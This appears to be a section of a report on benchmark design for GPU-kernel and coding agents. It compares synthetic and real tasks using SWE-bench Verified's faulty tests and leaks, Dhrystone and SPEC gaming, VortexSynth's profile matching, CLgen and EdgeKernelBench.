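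Synthetic tasks require less equipment and preparation than tasks derived from real forward passes, because nobody has to load a model's weights, reserve several GPUs or keep up with changes in serving software. The saving is especially large for chip designers. *VortexSynth* (Pu, Park et al., 2026) presents benchmarks for Vortex, an open-source GPU design that researchers study in a simulator. Running a full model once in the simulator can take days, so the benchmarks test single kernels instead.

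### Real software problems with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how a suite of real tasks can go wrong. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model receives a user's report of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's changes. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, 93 software developers helped select the problems, with three reviewing each one. But Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors.

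OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. This means at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole suite, are seriously faulty.

Many of the faults exist because the tasks are real. The hidden tests come from the original developers, who wrote them to check their own fix. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. Someone writing a task from scratch could make the tests match the description.

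The answers had leaked as well. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem text word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem from only its ID number. These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

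OpenAI stopped reporting results on the suite, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, rather than synthetic tasks, and found fewer and milder leaks there. It also called for more tasks that experts write privately.

Kernel suites are less vulnerable to faulty tests because their checkers compare arrays of numbers, so the names inside the agent's code don't matter. FastKernels also gives the agent the required interface in advance. But kernel suites are just as vulnerable to leaks wherever the baseline is weaker than the published kernels.

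### Dhrystone and matrix300

Computer makers had a similar dispute in the 1980s. In 1984, the engineer Reinhold Weicker published Dhrystone, a small synthetic program for comparing processors. He matched its mix of assignments, branches and procedure calls to statistics he had collected on real programs. But Dhrystone did no useful work, so a good compiler could delete parts of it without changing any result that mattered. It also spent much of its time copying and comparing short strings of fixed length, and compiler writers found special shortcuts for those operations. Weicker released a second version in 1988 to make the deletions harder.

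A group of computer makers founded SPEC that year to create a better standard. Its first suite, in 1989, had ten programs, including a widely used C compiler and a circuit simulator. Another, matrix300, multiplied 300-by-300 matrices and spent nearly all of its time on a single line of code. Compilers were soon rearranging that calculation to keep the numbers in fast memory, which made the program several times faster. SPEC's overall score was a geometric mean, so making one of the ten programs eight times as fast would raise it by 23%, even for a customer who never multiplied matrices. SPEC left matrix300 out of its 1992 suite.

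The compilers' rearrangement was legitimate and also helped real programs that multiply large matrices, but matrix300 was hardly a real application, so on its own it is weak evidence that real programs can be gamed. A better example is eqntott, a working tool that turned logical equations into truth tables. It spent most of its time in one short comparison function, and compiler writers tuned for that too. SPEC dropped it in 1995. Both programs were easy targets because a few lines of code took most of the running time, regardless of whether they were written for practical use. SPEC still uses real applications but replaces the suite every several years.

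### Matching a synthetic kernel to a real one

Weicker matched Dhrystone to the text of real programs, but that text poorly predicted what the hardware would do after compilation. Pu and colleagues matched the behaviour of the hardware instead. They started with three AI models that control robots and picked the kernels that took the most GPU time. Many of these were closed-source NVIDIA library kernels, which can't run on Vortex, so Claude Opus 5 had to write replacements that computed the same results and used the GPU in the same way.

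To compare two kernels, the team measures up to ten properties, such as how often the data is already in fast memory and how much of the GPU is busy. Each property m gives a difference $d_m$ between 0 and 1, and the profile distance is their average:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m$$

For a percentage, $d_m$ is the gap between the new kernel's value, c, and the original's, r, divided by 100. For memory speed and arithmetic per byte, it is $|\log_2(c/r)|/5$, so doubling the value counts the same as halving it.

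Claude changes one aspect of the kernel at a time. It writes a version for NVIDIA GPUs, where the team can measure the profile, and a matching version for Vortex. If both give the right output and D falls by more than 0.005, the change stays.

One of the 26 kernels multiplies matrices in the attention step of π0, a robot-control model. The first version's distance from the original, D, was 0.2397. It found its data in the nearest cache (a small, fast memory) only 14% of the time, compared with 89% for the original. Changing how it loaded data closed most of that gap. The last successful change made neighbouring GPU threads read memory in a less orderly pattern, as they do in the original. A benchmark for fast kernels would discourage this change, but here it brought D down to 0.0820. About half of the remaining distance comes from the arithmetic per byte, which stayed near a quarter of the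 original's.

Final distances (D) for the 26 kernels range from 0.037 to 0.250, and half are below 0.1. Two kernels never improved on their first version. Pu and colleagues don't say what distance would count as close enough, and they measure the profile on the NVIDIA version, not on Vortex. Claude also worked to reduce D, so a low D partly shows that it succeeded. Comparing properties left out of D would be a more independent check. The most convincing test would be to try a hardware change on both the original and the rebuilt kernel and see whether it helps both by the same amount.

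These kernels are only partly synthetic, because their operators and shapes come from real models, but the same check could work for a fully invented task. A designer could have an expert write a good kernel for the task, profile the kernel, and keep the task if the profile resembles that of an important production kernel. This would show that the task puts similar demands on the GPU, but only agents' results can show whether it puts similar demands on an agent.

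### Programs written by a neural network

Compiler researchers have tested generated programs against real code more directly. *Synthesizing Benchmarks for Predictive Modeling* (Cummins et al., 2017) introduced CLgen, a neural network trained on GPU programs from GitHub to generate new ones. Human programmers struggled to tell its programs from real code. CLgen's purpose was to supply training data for a second model, which predicts whether a program will run faster on a CPU or a GPU. Adding the generated programs to that model's training data improved the performance of the code it assigned to each processor by 1.27×. The programs also exposed weaknesses in how the model's inputs were described, and fixing those improved performance by a further 4.3×.

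Two years later, Andrés Goens and colleagues, including Cummins, asked whether the neural network had been necessary. In *A Case Study on Machine Learning for Synthesizing Benchmarks*, they compared CLgen's programs with the GitHub code it had learned from. For the same prediction problem, the generated programs gave no benefit over a simpler method that used the GitHub code directly. The original improvement was therefore real but wasn't evidence for synthetic programs in particular.

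Later generators targeted specific gaps. BenchPress, which Foivos Tsimpourlas and colleagues introduced in 2022, generates programs with chosen properties, such as a given mix of operations. Its programs matched the properties of an established set of GPU programs more closely than CLgen's programs or human-written code from GitHub did. Generated programs seem most useful where real code is scarce, and a designer can check this by comparing them with whatever real code is available. But these studies evaluated the programs mainly as training data, and a program that helps train a predictor may not be a good test of an agent.

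### Suites that use both

A benchmark doesn't have to choose one kind of task. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeKernelBench*, cover three sizes of task for phones, robots and other small devices: basic operators, groups of operators, and small models. All the tasks have a traceable source, so the suite mixes simple tasks with complex ones, not invented with real. GPT-5.6 had one attempt at each task for a phone's processor:

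| | Compiled | Correct | Faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic operators (91 tasks) | 87.9% | 82.4% | 46.2% |
| Groups of operators (93) | 68.8% | 62.4% | 15.1% |
| Small models (20) | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the drop in correctness between the first two rows comes from code that didn't compile. Only 5.5% of the basic kernels and 6.4% of the grouped ones compiled and then gave wrong answers. For small models the figure was 20%, though that is only four tasks. A single average over the 204 tasks would hide this and mostly reflect the two easier levels.

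FastKernels uses isolated tests to give agents quick feedback and whole models to rank them. Synthetic tasks could make that feedback more useful. For example, after seeing position-encoding kernels break whole models because they assumed a fixed batch size, a designer could write a few tiny tasks that use unrelated operators at many batch sizes. An agent that failed those too would probably have a general problem with changing sizes, while one that passed might only have misunderstood position encoding.

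Scores on synthetic tasks and on whole models should stay separate, because an average would let an agent offset broken models with high scores on easy tasks. To use the synthetic tasks for prediction too, the designers would have to show that agents that do better on them also do better in whole models. FastKernels includes five agents, which is too few to show this with any confidence.
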